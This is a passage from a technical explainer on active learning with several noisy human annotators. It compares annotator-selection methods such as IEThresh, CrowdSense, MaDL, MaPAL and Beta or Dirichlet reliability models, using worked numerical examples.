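C × (α·x + β)² − (w_t·x + γ_t)

The first term is zero when the classifier gives the item a 50% chance of being positive, and it grows as the classifier becomes more certain. The second term rewards reliability. C sets the balance between them. (Yan and colleagues' own formula uses a variant in which the annotator term measures error, so they add it. They also let the optimizer spread weight over several annotators, which makes the problem easier to solve.)

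For example, suppose three emails are waiting for labels:

| Email | Classifier's probability of a complaint | Best annotator's reliability | Score if C = 1 | Score if C = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 60% | 90% | −2.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 95% | 90% | 6.5 | 171 |

With C = 1, the rule picks email 2, which is slightly less uncertain than email 1 but has an annotator who can label it. With C = 20, it picks email 1, as a sequential rule would.

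The published formula doesn't limit the ideal item's features, so an optimizer can usually keep lowering the score by moving the item further along the classifier's boundary, where some annotator's predicted reliability approaches 100%. A project with a fixed pool of items can avoid this flaw by scoring the real items directly. With 300 items and five annotators, that takes only 1,500 short calculations per round.

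Yan and colleagues compared the full method with three alternatives. The first chose items the same way but took the majority vote of all the annotators. The second chose items at random and used the annotator model to decide whom to ask. The third chose items at random and took the majority vote.

Their main test with real annotators used 1,000 sentences from scientific texts, each labelled by five people for polarity, focus and evidence. The models started with 300 sentences, could request labels for another 300, and were tested on the remaining 400. The full method was the most accurate on all three kinds of label. Choosing items at random and using the annotator model came second, and choosing items at random and using majority voting came last, even though majority voting had the advantage of five labels for every new sentence.

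The other tests used simulated specialists on three public datasets, with five random splits of each. The full method again performed best, but the differences between methods were modest. The results appear only as curves, with the accuracies of all four methods between 78% and 86% on the first dataset, 64% and 74% on the second, and 69% and 75% on the third.

None of the alternatives chose annotators by a single reliability figure, so the experiments can't show whether estimating how each annotator's reliability varies between items works better than using one overall figure. The sentences also had 292 features, so there were 293 numbers to estimate for each annotator, who had labelled at most 300 sentences at the start.

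Using galaxy data, Yan and colleagues simulated three annotators, each 80% reliable in one cluster and 55% reliable elsewhere. In 600 rounds the method never chose the first annotator, whose cluster was far from the classifier's boundary. This was sensible, because labels from that cluster would have improved the classifier little. But another limit is that the rule makes no allowance for exploration, so it could also neglect someone whose expertise it had underestimated.

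### Asking annotators what they know

Annotators may know which items they are good at, and the survey by Herde and colleagues describes several models that use this knowledge. Zhong and colleagues let annotators answer "uncertain" and train a second classifier for each annotator, with the items that annotator labelled as positive examples and the items marked "uncertain" as negative ones. The classifier can then predict whether the annotator will know the answer to a new item.

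Ni and Ling ask each annotator for a confidence score with each label. To predict an annotator's reliability on a new item, they average the scores that annotator gave on the most similar items, giving closer items more weight. If an annotator was 90% confident on an item at distance 1 and 50% confident on an item at distance 2, the weights are 1 and 1/2 and the prediction is (0.9 + 0.25) / 1.5 = 77%. Donmez and Carbonell reduce the number of questions by grouping similar items into clusters and asking each annotator only about the item nearest the centre of each cluster.

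Methods that use self-reported confidence can estimate a person's expertise without a second opinion or a gold question. But they rely on people knowing when they are wrong, and the Dunning–Kruger effect suggests that the least skilled often don't. Suppose a weak annotator reports 95% confidence on familiar items and 85% on unfamiliar ones, but is right 70% and 50% of the time. A strong but modest colleague reports 80% on everything and is right 90% of the time. Choosing the person with the higher reported confidence would always select the weak annotator. The weak annotator's scores still correctly rank familiar items above unfamiliar ones, so confidence is safer for choosing which items to give one person than for choosing between people. A few gold questions per person could help correct for overconfidence or underconfidence.

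The best test of self-reported confidence here is *dopanim* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of photographs of easily confused animal species. Twenty student assistants labelled about 10,500 images of 15 species and were right 67% of the time. They set sliders to show how likely they thought each species was. More confident labels were generally more accurate, but when the students were most confident they overestimated how often they were right.

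Even so, weighting the votes by the confidence students gave on the sliders was useful. Herde and colleagues retrained a classifier with these weights on seven subsets of the labels, and it improved on six. The gain was 9 percentage points on a subset containing the worst available label for each image, but only 0.8 points on the full data. These results pool all twenty students, so they don't show whether the weakest ones misjudge themselves most. The students' scores on factual questions about wildlife also correlated strongly with their accuracy, which suggests a short quiz could be a useful check on confidence.

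### Neural versions

The logistic model can only represent expertise that rises or falls steadily with each feature, and raw pixels are poor features for this purpose. Herde, Huseljic and Sick (2023), in *Multi-annotator Deep Learning*, replaced both parts of the model with neural networks in a system called MaDL. One network predicts the item's class. The other turns the annotator and the item into two short lists of numbers, 16 each by default, and combines them into a confusion matrix for that person on that item. The probability that annotator t gives label l to item x is then

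Σ over classes k of P(class k, given x) × P(t reports l, given class k and x)

MaDL adjusts both networks at once to make the observed labels as probable as possible, so it doesn't need EM's alternating steps. Dawid and Skene's method could swap the classes for the whole dataset. The problem is worse for a model with a separate matrix for every item, which could in principle swap them on only some items. To counter this, MaDL starts training from the assumption that every annotator is right 80% of the time.

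The system also gives less weight to annotators whose lists of numbers are similar, to limit the influence of groups who make the same mistakes. In one simulation, eleven specialists with identical error patterns got an average weight of 0.43, while an independent specialist got 4.06.

Herde and colleagues trained MaDL with and without item-dependent reliability, a direct comparison that Yan's selection experiments lack. They used two datasets labeled by real crowd workers. In MUSIC, 44 people sorted 700 audio clips into ten genres, and in LABELME, 59 people sorted 1,000 images into eight classes. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on new items.

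| Reliability within each item or class | MUSIC, same for all items | MUSIC, varies by item | LABELME, same for all items | LABELME, varies by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One figure for all classes | 71.8% | 71.3% | 81.5% | 81.6% |
| One figure per class | 72.0% | 71.4% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| Full confusion matrix | 72.5% | 74.3% | 85.9% | 86.7% |

Item dependence helped only in combination with a full confusion matrix. It added 1.8 points on MUSIC, about the size of the variation between training runs, and 0.8 points on LABELME. On LABELME, moving from one figure per person to a full matrix added 4.4 points without item dependence, so which classes a person confuses seems to matter most there.

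However, improving the classifier and choosing annotators better are separate goals. In simulations on pictures of letters, item dependence barely changed the classifier's accuracy, but it raised the accuracy of predictions about whether an annotator would be right, which a selection rule needs, from 69.1% to 76.6%. Eight of the ten simulated annotators had expertise that varied between clusters, so the gain was partly a result of the simulation's design. Herde and colleagues could not measure the gain for the real crowd workers, because nobody had collected those workers' labels on the test items.

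Herde and colleagues found that methods with item-dependent reliability were not consistently better on the *dopanim* data than methods that used only the class, even though the data should suit item-dependent models well. Each student gave about 2,600 labels, and some took extra tutorials on particular groups of animals, so their expertise differed by design. On the full data, the best method of each kind reached 84.2%, compared with 80.3% for majority voting and 89.0% for training on the true labels. An item-dependent method called annot-mix ranked first on average over the seven subsets, but it also blends training examples together, which may explain its lead.

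One reason for the tie may be that a tutorial on a group of animals improves a student's accuracy on those species, which a class-dependent model can already represent. An item-dependent model can improve on it only when a person's accuracy varies within a class, for example between clear and blurry photographs of the same species.

### How many labels each person must give

Nobody has established the minimum number of labels needed per annotator, but the number of quantities to estimate gives a rough idea. A full confusion matrix for 15 classes has 210 free numbers per person, before allowing for any variation between items. For a logistic model like Yan's, a common rule of thumb in statistics is to have at least ten examples of the rarer outcome per weight. With the cardiologists' 24 features, that means 240 errors, which would take about 800 labels from an annotator who is wrong 30% of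 the time. Somebody must also know or estimate which labels were wrong.

Most crowdsourced datasets contain far fewer labels per person. Herde and colleagues list averages of 43 for LABELME and 137 for a set of labelled tweets. Neural models need fewer labels from each person, because all annotators share most of the network and only a short list of numbers is specific to each one. In the *dopanim* tests, annot-mix still ranked first on subsets with about 520 labels per student. But when there are few labels per person or many classes, Herde and colleagues suggest leaving out the item's features or simplifying the matrix.

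Newer methods are designed to need less data. *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025) first trains a system on other tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few noisy labels. One of its tests uses the 25 least accurate of the 2,571 annotators in CIFAR-10H, an image dataset. *REALM* (2026) estimates annotators' reliability while fine-tuning a language model, and finds that this works better than combining the labels first. It attributes errors to the people who made them instead of identifying individual bad examples.

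Good results may also be harder to get in practice than in these benchmarks. The MaDL experiments used a small set of true labels to choose training settings such as the learning rate, which a project with only noisy labels can't do. *crowd-hpo* (2025) is a benchmark for choosing settings under more realistic conditions. A project with some gold questions can set part of them aside and check whether item-dependent estimates predict each person's mistakes better than a confusion matrix does. If they don't, the confusion matrix is the safer basis for choosing whom to ask.

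## Choosing by the upper end of an interval: IEThresh

Always asking whoever has the highest estimated reliability can exclude a good annotator after a few early mistakes. Suppose A is right 90% of the time and B 75% of the time, and each has labelled four emails. There is a 5% chance that A got at least two wrong and so has a score of 50% or lower. If that happens and B started reasonably well, B's score will settle near 75% and probably never drop below A's, so every later email will go to B. Overrating an annotator corrects itself, because the annotator keeps getting queries and making errors that lower the score.

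Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2009), in *Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling*, avoided this problem by ranking annotators by the upper end of a confidence interval around their score. They called the method IEThresh, for "Interval Estimate Threshold". Interval estimation comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions give good results. An annotator can have a high upper bound because of a good record, which is a reason to use their labels, or because of a very short one, which is a reason to find out more about them.

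### How the method works

An annotator scores 1 for a label that matches the majority answer on the item and 0 for any other label. The upper bound is

mean score + t × s / √N

where N is the number of scores and s is their standard deviation. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the extra uncertainty of small samples. For a two-sided 95% interval it is 12.7 with two scores, 3.2 with four and 2.0 with forty.

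Each round has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on the labels so far and pick the most useful item, such as the one it is least sure about.
2. Calculate every annotator's upper bound.
3. Ask everyone whose bound is at least a fraction ε of the highest bound.
4. Take the majority answer as the item's label, and score the people who answered.

With ε = 0 the project asks every annotator, and with ε = 1 it asks only the annotator with the highest bound, or all of them if several tie.

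Each annotator starts with two imaginary answers, one right and one wrong. Without these, someone who missed the first two items would have a mean and standard deviation of 0, so their upper bound would also be 0 and IEThresh would never select them again. With the imaginary answers, the same person has 1 right answer out of 4 and an upper bound above 1.

| Record, including the two starting answers | Mean | t × s / √N | Upper bound |
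|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 6.35 | 6.85 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.55 |
| 24 of 40 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| 32 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.93 |

Someone who agreed with the majority 3 times in 4 has an upper bound of 1.55, and someone who agreed 32 times in 40 has one of 0.93. The method therefore asks the first person, who has the lower mean but the shorter record. A bound can exceed 1, though a probability can't, because the method only uses the bounds to compare annotators. As records get longer, the margin above the mean shrinks and the ranking comes to depend on the mean.

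Suppose five annotators start together and ε is 0.9. All have a bound of 6.85, so all five label the first email. Four of them say "complaint" and the fifth, E, disagrees. The four now have bounds of 2.10 and E has 1.77, which is below the cut-off of 0.9 × 2.10 = 1.89, so only the four label the second email. They agree again, and their bounds fall to 1.55. E's bound is still 1.77, which is now the highest, so E gets the third email, having missed only the second.

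scikit-activeml, a Python library for active learning, can select more annotators than the original rule because its source code adds 1 to every bound before applying the cut-off. With the library's default ε of 0.9 and a best annotator's bound of 0.95, the original rule selects everyone with a bound of at least 0.855, while the library selects everyone with at least 0.755.

### How well it worked

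Donmez and colleagues compared IEThresh with asking every annotator about every item and with choosing annotators at random. On datasets such as UCI mushroom, a public collection of mushroom descriptions marked as edible or poisonous, IEThresh reached a given accuracy with less than half the queries needed when asking everyone and less than a third of those needed when choosing at random.

According to *Selective Sampling of Labelers for Approximating the Crowd* (Ertekin, Hirsh and Rudin, 2012), the algorithm in these tests first learned the annotators' qualities on a training set, and then the single best annotator labelled a separate test set. The results are good evidence that learning who is reliable helps, but weaker evidence for using the upper bound, because neither of the two alternatives learned anything about the annotators.

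Ertekin and colleagues also tested IEThresh against their own method, CrowdSense, which treats inexperienced annotators in the opposite way. Its estimate of an annotator's quality is

(agreements + K) / (labels + 2K)

which pulls short records towards 50%. With K = 10, a record of 3 out of 4 gives 54% and a record of 32 out of 40 gives 70%, so the experienced annotator ranks first. To keep exploring, CrowdSense asks the two annotators with the highest estimates and a third chosen at random. It then weights their votes by estimated quality and asks more people if the result is close.

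The comparison of IEThresh and CrowdSense used four datasets and averaged the results over 100 runs. One dataset contained film ratings by 11 people, converted into votes for or against each film. In the other three, the annotators were computer programs. The goal was to predict the majority vote of the whole group while asking only some of its members. On the film ratings, the majority vote of six randomly chosen people matched that of the whole group 83.7% of the time. Both methods did better than that, and CrowdSense was more accurate than IEThresh for the same budget on all four datasets.

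CrowdSense's lead doesn't prove that cautious estimates are better than optimistic ones, because CrowdSense also weights votes and decides how many people to ask about each item. But further tests on the film ratings support its mix of exploration and exploitation. Accuracy fell when a third top-rated annotator replaced the random one, and also when two or all three annotators were chosen at random.

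### Simpler ways to keep exploring

Zhao and colleagues' two simpler rules, mentioned in the previous section, are proportional selection, which chooses each annotator with probability proportional to their estimated reliability, and epsilon-greedy selection. The epsilon-greedy rule usually chooses the annotator with the highest estimate, but on each query it has a small probability ε of choosing one at random instead. This ε is unrelated to IEThresh's cut-off.

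Suppose four annotators have 40 scores each, and the estimates happen to be correct:

| Annotator | Estimated reliability | Proportional: chance of selection | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1: chance of selection | IEThresh: upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 92.5% | 1.00 |
| B | 80% | 27% | 2.5% | 0.93 |
| C | 70% | 23% | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| D | 60% | 20% | 2.5% | 0.76 |

Proportional selection barely differs from choosing at random. Its labels are right 76.7% of the time on average, compared with 75% for random choice, because reliabilities between 60% and 90% give similar chances of selection. Epsilon-greedy selection does much better, at 88.5%, only 1.5 points below always asking A. However, it explores slowly. B, C and D each get one query in forty, so twenty new labels from each would take about 800 queries. Its exploration also doesn't use the reliability estimates, so D would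 keep getting queries even after thousands of labels had confirmed that D is the weakest of the four.

IEThresh explores annotators who have few scores. In this example, the cut-off is 0.9 × 1.00 = 0.90, so it selects A and B. If A keeps agreeing with the majority 90% of the time, A's upper bound slowly falls, and C qualifies again once A has about 200 scores. D would not qualify again, because the cut-off would never fall below 0.81. Excluding D is reasonable, given 40 scores averaging 60%. But if D's score is wrong for a reason other than bad luck, the two simpler rules are more likely to reveal the mistake, because they never stop asking D.

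A project can also do all its exploration at the start. Herde and colleagues describe several methods in which every annotator labels the same initial set of items and the project estimates reliability from those labels. This is simple and gives everyone an equal trial, but the project has to guess how large the initial set should be, and these methods never revise the estimates.

### When annotators charge different prices

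IEThresh ignores prices, so it would choose a slightly better annotator who costs ten times as much. Zheng, Scott and Deng (2010), in *Active Learning from Multiple Noisy Labelers with Varied Costs*, extended it to annotators whose prices are known but whose accuracies are not. They introduced an "adjusted cost" that puts annotators with different prices and accuracies on the same scale. This is necessary because it takes nine annotators who are each 70% accurate to beat one who is 90% accurate by majority vote. If the vote has to match the better annotator, the cheaper labels are worth buying only if each costs less than about a ninth as much.

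Their method, IEAdjCost, has two phases. In the first, it selects annotators by the same upper bound as IEThresh and tracks the width of each interval, 2 × t × s / √N. It treats an annotator's estimate as precise enough once the width falls below a limit between 0.2 and 0.4. When a set fraction of the annotators meet this limit, the method searches for a cheap group of that size whose combined performance is high enough. If it finds one, it enters the second phase and sends every later query to that group.

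For an annotator who is right about 80% of the time, narrowing the interval to a width of 0.4 takes about 19 labels, and narrowing it to 0.2 takes about 65. The looser limit gives only a rough test, since an interval of 20 points either side can't distinguish a 90% annotator from a 75% one. The stricter limit requires a lot of labels if there are many annotators. Herde and colleagues consider the number of settings to choose a major disadvantage of the method. These include the interval limit, the fraction of annotators and the required performance.

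Fixing the group saves money on exploration, but nobody will notice if a member's work gets worse. IEThresh keeps scoring people, but it reacts slowly because it gives old and new labels equal weight. Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, later dropped the assumption that accuracy stays constant.

A fixed group also can't take advantage of specialists. *Cost-Effective Active Learning from Diverse Labelers* (2017) assumes that annotators charge in proportion to their overall quality, but points out that a cheap annotator may still be accurate on particular items. Its selection rule therefore chooses the item and the annotator together. It estimates how accurate an annotator will be on a new item from how often they agreed with the majority on similar items in an initial set that everyone labelled.

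### Stopping when a label is certain enough

IEThresh fixes the number of people to ask about an item before any of them answers. If it selects five and the first three agree, it still asks the other two. Welinder and Perona (2010), in *Online crowdsourcing*, instead requested labels for an item until the probability of the leading answer passed a chosen level, using estimates of each annotator's reliability.

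Suppose complaints and non-complaints are equally common, every annotator is right 80% of the time, and errors are independent. Each vote for "complaint" multiplies the odds of a complaint by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each vote against divides them by 4. To be 95% certain, the firm needs odds of at least 19 to 1. A lead of two votes gives 16 to 1, which is just short, and a lead of three gives 64 to 1, or 98.5%. So the firm stops at three labels if they all agree and continues if they don't.

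On average this takes 4.8 labels per email and leaves 1.5% of emails wrongly labelled. A fixed panel of nine would get 2.0% wrong and a panel of eleven 1.2%, so adaptive stopping roughly halves the number of labels. Choosing better annotators saves more labels, because if everyone is right 90% of the time, two matching labels give odds of 81 to 1 that they are correct.

CrowdSense has a different stopping rule: it stops when one more vote could not change the label. It adds up the quality estimates of the annotators who said "complaint", subtracts those of the annotators who said the opposite, and checks whether the next-best annotator could reverse the result by voting against the current leader. Suppose the first three annotators have estimates of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60, and the next-best has 0.70. If the three agree, their total is 2.15, and an opposing vote would reduce it to 1.45, so CrowdSense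 stops and the project saves the price of another vote. If the second annotator disagrees with the other two, the total is 0.65, and an opposing vote would reverse the result, so CrowdSense asks the next-best annotator.

Adaptive stopping needs realistic reliability estimates. If a project estimates that its annotators are 90% reliable when they are actually 70% reliable, it will stop after two matching labels with a calculated certainty of 98.8%, when the true figure is 84.5%. Upper bounds are useful for deciding whom to ask, but they overstate reliability by design, so they are unsuitable for deciding when to stop. A project should base that decision on the mean or on a probability distribution over the annotator's reliability.

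### When the majority is wrong

IEThresh scores annotators by their agreement with the majority, whose accuracy depends on the annotators in it. Even when errors are independent, this makes annotators look more alike than they are. In the earlier example of one annotator at 90% and two at 70%, the first agrees with the majority of the three 87% of the time and the others 79% of the time, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 8. If the weaker two are right only 55% of the time, the scores are 79% and 75%, and a gap of 35 points shrinks to less than 4. The method would therefore need far more labels to find the good annotator in the second group, where finding them matters most.

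Shared mistakes can reverse the ranking of annotators. Suppose 20% of the emails are politely worded complaints. Four careless annotators mark all of these as "not a complaint" but label everything else correctly, so each is right 80% of the time. A fifth annotator, A, is right 95% of the time. The careless four always form the majority, and A agrees with them on only 77% of emails, so A ranks last.

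After 38 emails, each careless annotator has a record of 39 out of 40, including the starting answers, and an upper bound of 1.03. A, the only person who recognises polite complaints, has about 30 out of 40 and a bound of 0.89. With ε = 0.9 the cut-off is 0.92, so the method drops A. While the other four keep agreeing with one another, their bounds stay above 1 and the cut-off stays above 0.90, so A never returns. Using the upper bound protects annotators from an unlucky start, but not from having their correct answers scored as wrong.

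Scores are also meaningless when only one person answers, because that person's label is always the majority. In the example with five annotators, E labelled the third email alone and was certain to score 1. The problem is worse when someone joins late. If the existing annotators all have records of 32 out of 40, a newcomer's bound is so high that nobody else passes the cut-off. The newcomer would label about thirty emails alone and reach a record of 31 out of 32, however bad the labels were. To prevent this, a project can ask at least three people about each item, as CrowdSense does.

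But asking several people about every item is expensive, and the first section described cases where the budget was better spent on labeling more items once each. Lin, Mausam and Weld reached a similar view in 2014, and added that the choice also depends on how complex a pattern the classifier can learn.

Scoring annotators on gold questions solves both problems with the majority, and it also works when only one person answers. According to Herde and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues did something similar by comparing crowd workers' labels with experts' labels. The formula for the upper bound can stay the same. If the 38 emails had been gold questions, A's bound would be about 1.01 and the four careless annotators' bounds about 0.91. At ε = 0.9, those four would still narrowly pass the cut-off and outvote A on every polite complaint, so the project would also need a stricter cut-off, such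 as ε = 0.95, at which it would ask only A.

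## A probability distribution for each annotator: the Beta annotator model

IEThresh's upper bound combines how good an annotator's record is and how short it is into one number. A distributional estimate keeps the two separate by assigning a probability to every possible value of the annotator's reliability, so a project can see both the best estimate and how far off it could be.

The usual choice is the Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. They work like counts of right and wrong answers:

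mean = a / (a + b)

variance = mean × (1 − mean) / (a + b + 1)

A project starts with a prior, often one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, which makes every reliability from 0 to 100% equally likely. Each right answer the annotator gives then adds 1 to a, and each wrong answer adds 1 to b.

| Record | Raw rate | a, b | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 right | 100% | 3, 1 | 75% | 19 points |
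| 90 of 100 right | 90% | 91, 11 | 89% | 3 points |

The experienced annotator has the higher mean, although the newcomer has the higher raw rate. Under these distributions, the probability that the newcomer is the better of the two is 29%.

The prior strongly affects the estimate when an annotator's record is short, but has almost no effect when it is long. With a prior of four imaginary right answers and one wrong one, the newcomer's mean rises from 75% to 86%, while the experienced annotator's stays between 89% and 90%. CrowdSense estimates an annotator's quality as the mean of a Beta distribution whose prior is K right answers and K wrong ones.

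### What the prior does and what the width does

The prior pulls estimates for annotators with few answers towards the average, which stops a newcomer from ranking first after two lucky answers. The mean of each annotator's distribution already includes this correction, but a selection rule that uses only the mean ignores the distribution's width, which shows how much a project could still learn about that annotator.

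Suppose a third annotator has 74 right answers out of 98. The mean of this annotator's distribution is 75%, the same as the newcomer's, but the standard deviation is 4 points instead of 19. The newcomer has a 39% chance of being more than 85% reliable, while the third annotator has less than a 1% chance. A rule that compares means would rank the two equally, although only the newcomer is worth trying out.

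One standard way to use the width is Thompson sampling, which draws a random value from each annotator's distribution and asks the annotator with the highest value. In a choice between the newcomer and the annotator with 90 out of 100, it would ask the newcomer 29% of the time at first, and that share would rise or fall as the newcomer's record grew.

Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on how much work remains. Giving 20 emails to the newcomer instead of the experienced annotator loses about 2.8 correct labels on average. If the trial revealed the newcomer's reliability exactly, the firm could send the remaining emails to whoever was better, which would gain an average of 1.6 correct labels per 100 emails. The trial would make up for that loss after about 175 more emails, so it is clearly worthwhile with 10,000 emails left but not with 100.

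### Counting only similar items

*Multi-annotator Probabilistic Active Learning* (Herde, Kottke and colleagues, 2021) introduced MaPAL, a selection method that uses a separate Beta distribution for each combination of annotator and item. According to the survey by Herde and colleagues, its Beta annotator model weights each of the annotator's past labels in proportion to how similar the labelled item is to the new one.

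Suppose annotator A has labelled 20 billing emails, 18 of them correctly, and 20 delivery emails, 11 of them correctly. Say that two emails on the same topic have a similarity of 1, and a billing and a delivery email have a similarity of 0.1. An email about a product recall, a topic A has never seen, has a similarity of 0.05 to all of them. With a prior of one right and one wrong answer, the model gives:

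| Topic of the new email | Weighted right answers | Weighted wrong answers | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 19.1 | 2.9 | 84% | 7 points |
| Delivery | 12.8 | 9.2 | 57.5% | 10 points |
| Product recall | 1.45 | 0.55 | 61% | 22 points |

A's 40 labels count as only two for recall emails, so the estimate moves towards the prior's 50% and the distribution is wide. Yan and colleagues' logistic model would also give a reliability for recall emails, but it wouldn't show that the estimate was based on almost no evidence.

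To determine which of A's past labels were right, the model compares them with the predictions of a classifier trained only on the other annotators' labels. If the training data included A's labels, the classifier would tend to agree with A, especially on emails that nobody else had labelled. Leaving them out also makes it possible to score A on an email that only A has labelled, which IEThresh can't do meaningfully.

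This classifier makes mistakes too, and the Beta distribution doesn't account for them. If the classifier is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and A is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, they agree on 74% of items. After 1,000 labels, A's distribution would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, but its mean would be 74%, 16 points below A's true accuracy. Sending A most of the queries makes this worse, because it leaves few labels for training the classifier used to assess A.

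The method also assumes that every item has one right answer. *ACTOR* (2023), which trains a separate output for each annotator, notes that MaPAL attributes disagreement to errors.

### Choosing by expected gain

MaPAL selects the item-annotator pair that should improve the classifier most. For each pair, it estimates the classifier's performance after each label the annotator might give, then averages these estimates, weighting each by the label's probability. The expected gain is this average minus the current performance.

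A simpler version counts only the accuracy of the label on the email itself. If A is 90% reliable and B is 70% reliable, one label adds the following number of percentage points:

| Classifier's probability of a complaint | Expected gain from A | Expected gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 10 |
| 75% | 15 | 0 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

For the second email, the firm's best guess is "complaint", with odds of 3 to 1. A's label carries odds of 9 to 1, so the firm would follow A and be right 90% of the time. If B said "not a complaint", the odds would fall to about 1.3 to 1, and the best guess would still be "complaint". B's label can't change the firm's guess, so its expected gain is zero. A rule that multiplies usefulness by reliability would still give it a positive score.

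But B's label could matter in combination with someone else's. If B and another annotator with 70% accuracy both said "not a complaint", the odds would drop to 0.55 to 1 and the answer would change. Asking both raises the expected accuracy from 75% to 80.5%. MaPAL can account for this because it simulates labels from several annotators on the same item. The framework it extends also gives more weight to items that resemble many others, because labeling one of these improves more of the classifier's predictions.

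### MaPAL's selection uses the mean

In the survey's account, the annotator performance that MaPAL uses is the mean of the Beta distribution:

(right + β₂) / (right + wrong + β₁ + β₂)

Here "right" and "wrong" are the similarity-weighted counts, and β₂ and β₁ are the numbers of imaginary right and wrong answers in the prior. Herde and colleagues say the model takes the uncertainty of its estimates into account, but in this formula the amount of evidence affects the result only through the prior. The only criteria they list for MaPAL's selection are the item's usefulness and the annotator's performance. So nothing in their description would make MaPAL favor a newcomer with a mean of 75% on an email over someone with a long record and the same mean.

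For a single label, the calculation requires only the mean of the annotator's distribution, because the mean is the probability that the next label is correct. The means are also sufficient for one label each from two annotators with independent distributions. The width of a distribution becomes useful when a label also provides information about the annotator that will affect later choices. A gain calculated only for the current item omits this benefit.

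Even the pull towards the average may be slight in practice. The example configuration in the MaPAL code sets beta_0 to 0.0001. If this is the value of both β₁ and β₂, someone with two right answers out of two has a mean of 99.995% and again ranks above someone with 90 out of 100. The prior would then matter only for annotators with almost no labels on similar items, whose estimates would be close to 50%.

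### How Herde and colleagues tested it, and what it costs to run

The experiments compared MaPAL with IEThresh, IEAdjCost, random selection and three methods that choose the item and the annotator together (CEAL, ALIO and Proactive). Some datasets, including a confidential one about electricity grids, had labels from real annotators. For the others, Herde and colleagues simulated annotators whose reliability was uniform, class-dependent or item-dependent. In the example run that accompanies the code, the budget is 40% of the available labels.

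Such a comparison tests the whole method, and none of the competitors is MaPAL with a raw accuracy rate in place of the Beta distribution. MaPAL could therefore win for reasons other than the Beta distribution. For example, it keeps updating its reliability estimates, while CEAL, ALIO and Proactive fix theirs at the start. The rankings may also not hold for other projects. Sayin, Krivosheev and colleagues (2021), in *A review and experimental analysis of active learning over crowdsourced data*, found that the performance of existing methods depended on how noisy the labels were, how the project combined them and what the task was.

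MaPAL takes a lot of computation. It has to judge each annotator against a classifier that excludes that person's labels, and looking ahead multiplies the number of cases it must consider. With ten annotators and two classes, there are 200 possible outcomes per item if one or two annotators answer, and 59,048 if any number may answer. The example configuration considers at most two annotators per item. Herde and colleagues ran 100 experiments at a time on a computer cluster and estimated that repeating them all on a personal computer would probably take several days. According to the survey, the Beta annotator model works only with a kernel-based classifier, so an ordinary neural network can't directly replace that classifier.

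### Looking one label ahead: the optimistic knowledge gradient

Chen, Lin and Zhou (2013), in *Optimistic Knowledge Gradient Policy for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowdsourcing*, used Beta distributions to decide how to spend a fixed labelling budget. They treated the project as a sequence of decisions, each depending on the labels so far. Dynamic programming can in principle find the best sequence by working backwards from the last label, but the number of possible situations grows so fast that this is practical only for very small projects. They therefore looked for a good rule that considers one label at a time.

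Their simplest case assumes that all annotators are reliable but some items are ambiguous. Each email has an unknown share of annotators who would call it a complaint, and the true label is "complaint" if that share is at least half. The Beta distribution here describes the email instead of the annotator. The table shows the probability that the firm's best guess is right, given a prior of one imaginary vote each way.

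| Votes so far | Now | If the next vote favours the leading label | If the next vote goes against it | Average gain | Best-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 75% | 25 points | 25 points |
| 1 to 0 | 75% | 87.5% | 50% | 0 | 12.5 points |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 69% | 69% | 19 points | 19 points |
| 2 to 0 | 87.5% | 94% | 69% | 0 | 6 points |

(Where neither label leads, the two outcomes are the same.)

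The ordinary knowledge gradient chooses the email with the highest average gain. The gain is zero for any email with a leading label, because a single vote can at most produce a tie. Once every email has one vote, all the gains are zero. If the rule chooses the first email on the list whenever gains are equal, it may spend the rest of the budget on that email. If it chooses at random, it does little better than spreading labels evenly.

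Chen and colleagues instead used the best-case gain, so they called their rule optimistic. This gain stays above zero and shrinks as evidence accumulates, so every email eventually gets more labels, and those with close votes get them sooner. They proved that the inferred labels become fully accurate as the budget grows without limit. MaPAL also addresses the weakness of looking only one label ahead, by simulating several labels.

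The full version also gives each annotator a Beta distribution and chooses the email and annotator together. In a test on 800 sentence pairs that Raykar and colleagues also used, each annotator's prior was equivalent to four right answers and one wrong. The longer account, *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014), reports that the method produced better labels than existing policies did for the same budget, on simulated and real data.

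However, the optimism concerns the outcome of the next vote, not the annotator's ability. The probability of each vote depends only on the annotator's mean reliability, so one more vote improves the accuracy of the email's label by the same amount whether it comes from a newcomer or an experienced annotator with the same mean. The rule therefore directs exploration more toward uncertain items than toward uncertain annotators.

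### Distributions over whole confusion matrices

A Beta distribution describes a single number, such as the probability of a correct answer. Bayesian classifier combination, which Ghahramani and Kim (2003) introduced to combine the outputs of several classifiers, covers the whole confusion matrix. It uses the same model of labels as Dawid and Skene's method but adds a probability distribution over each row of each annotator's matrix. This distribution is a Dirichlet, which extends the Beta to more than two outcomes and is also updated by counting.

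Suppose the firm sorts emails into complaints, questions and praise. The prior for how an annotator labels true complaints is three imaginary "complaint" answers, one "question" and one "praise". The annotator then labels four true complaints, marking two as complaints and two as questions. Adding these to the prior gives counts of 5, 3 and 1, so the estimated probabilities are 56%, 33% and 11%. Without the prior, they would be 50%, 50% and 0%.

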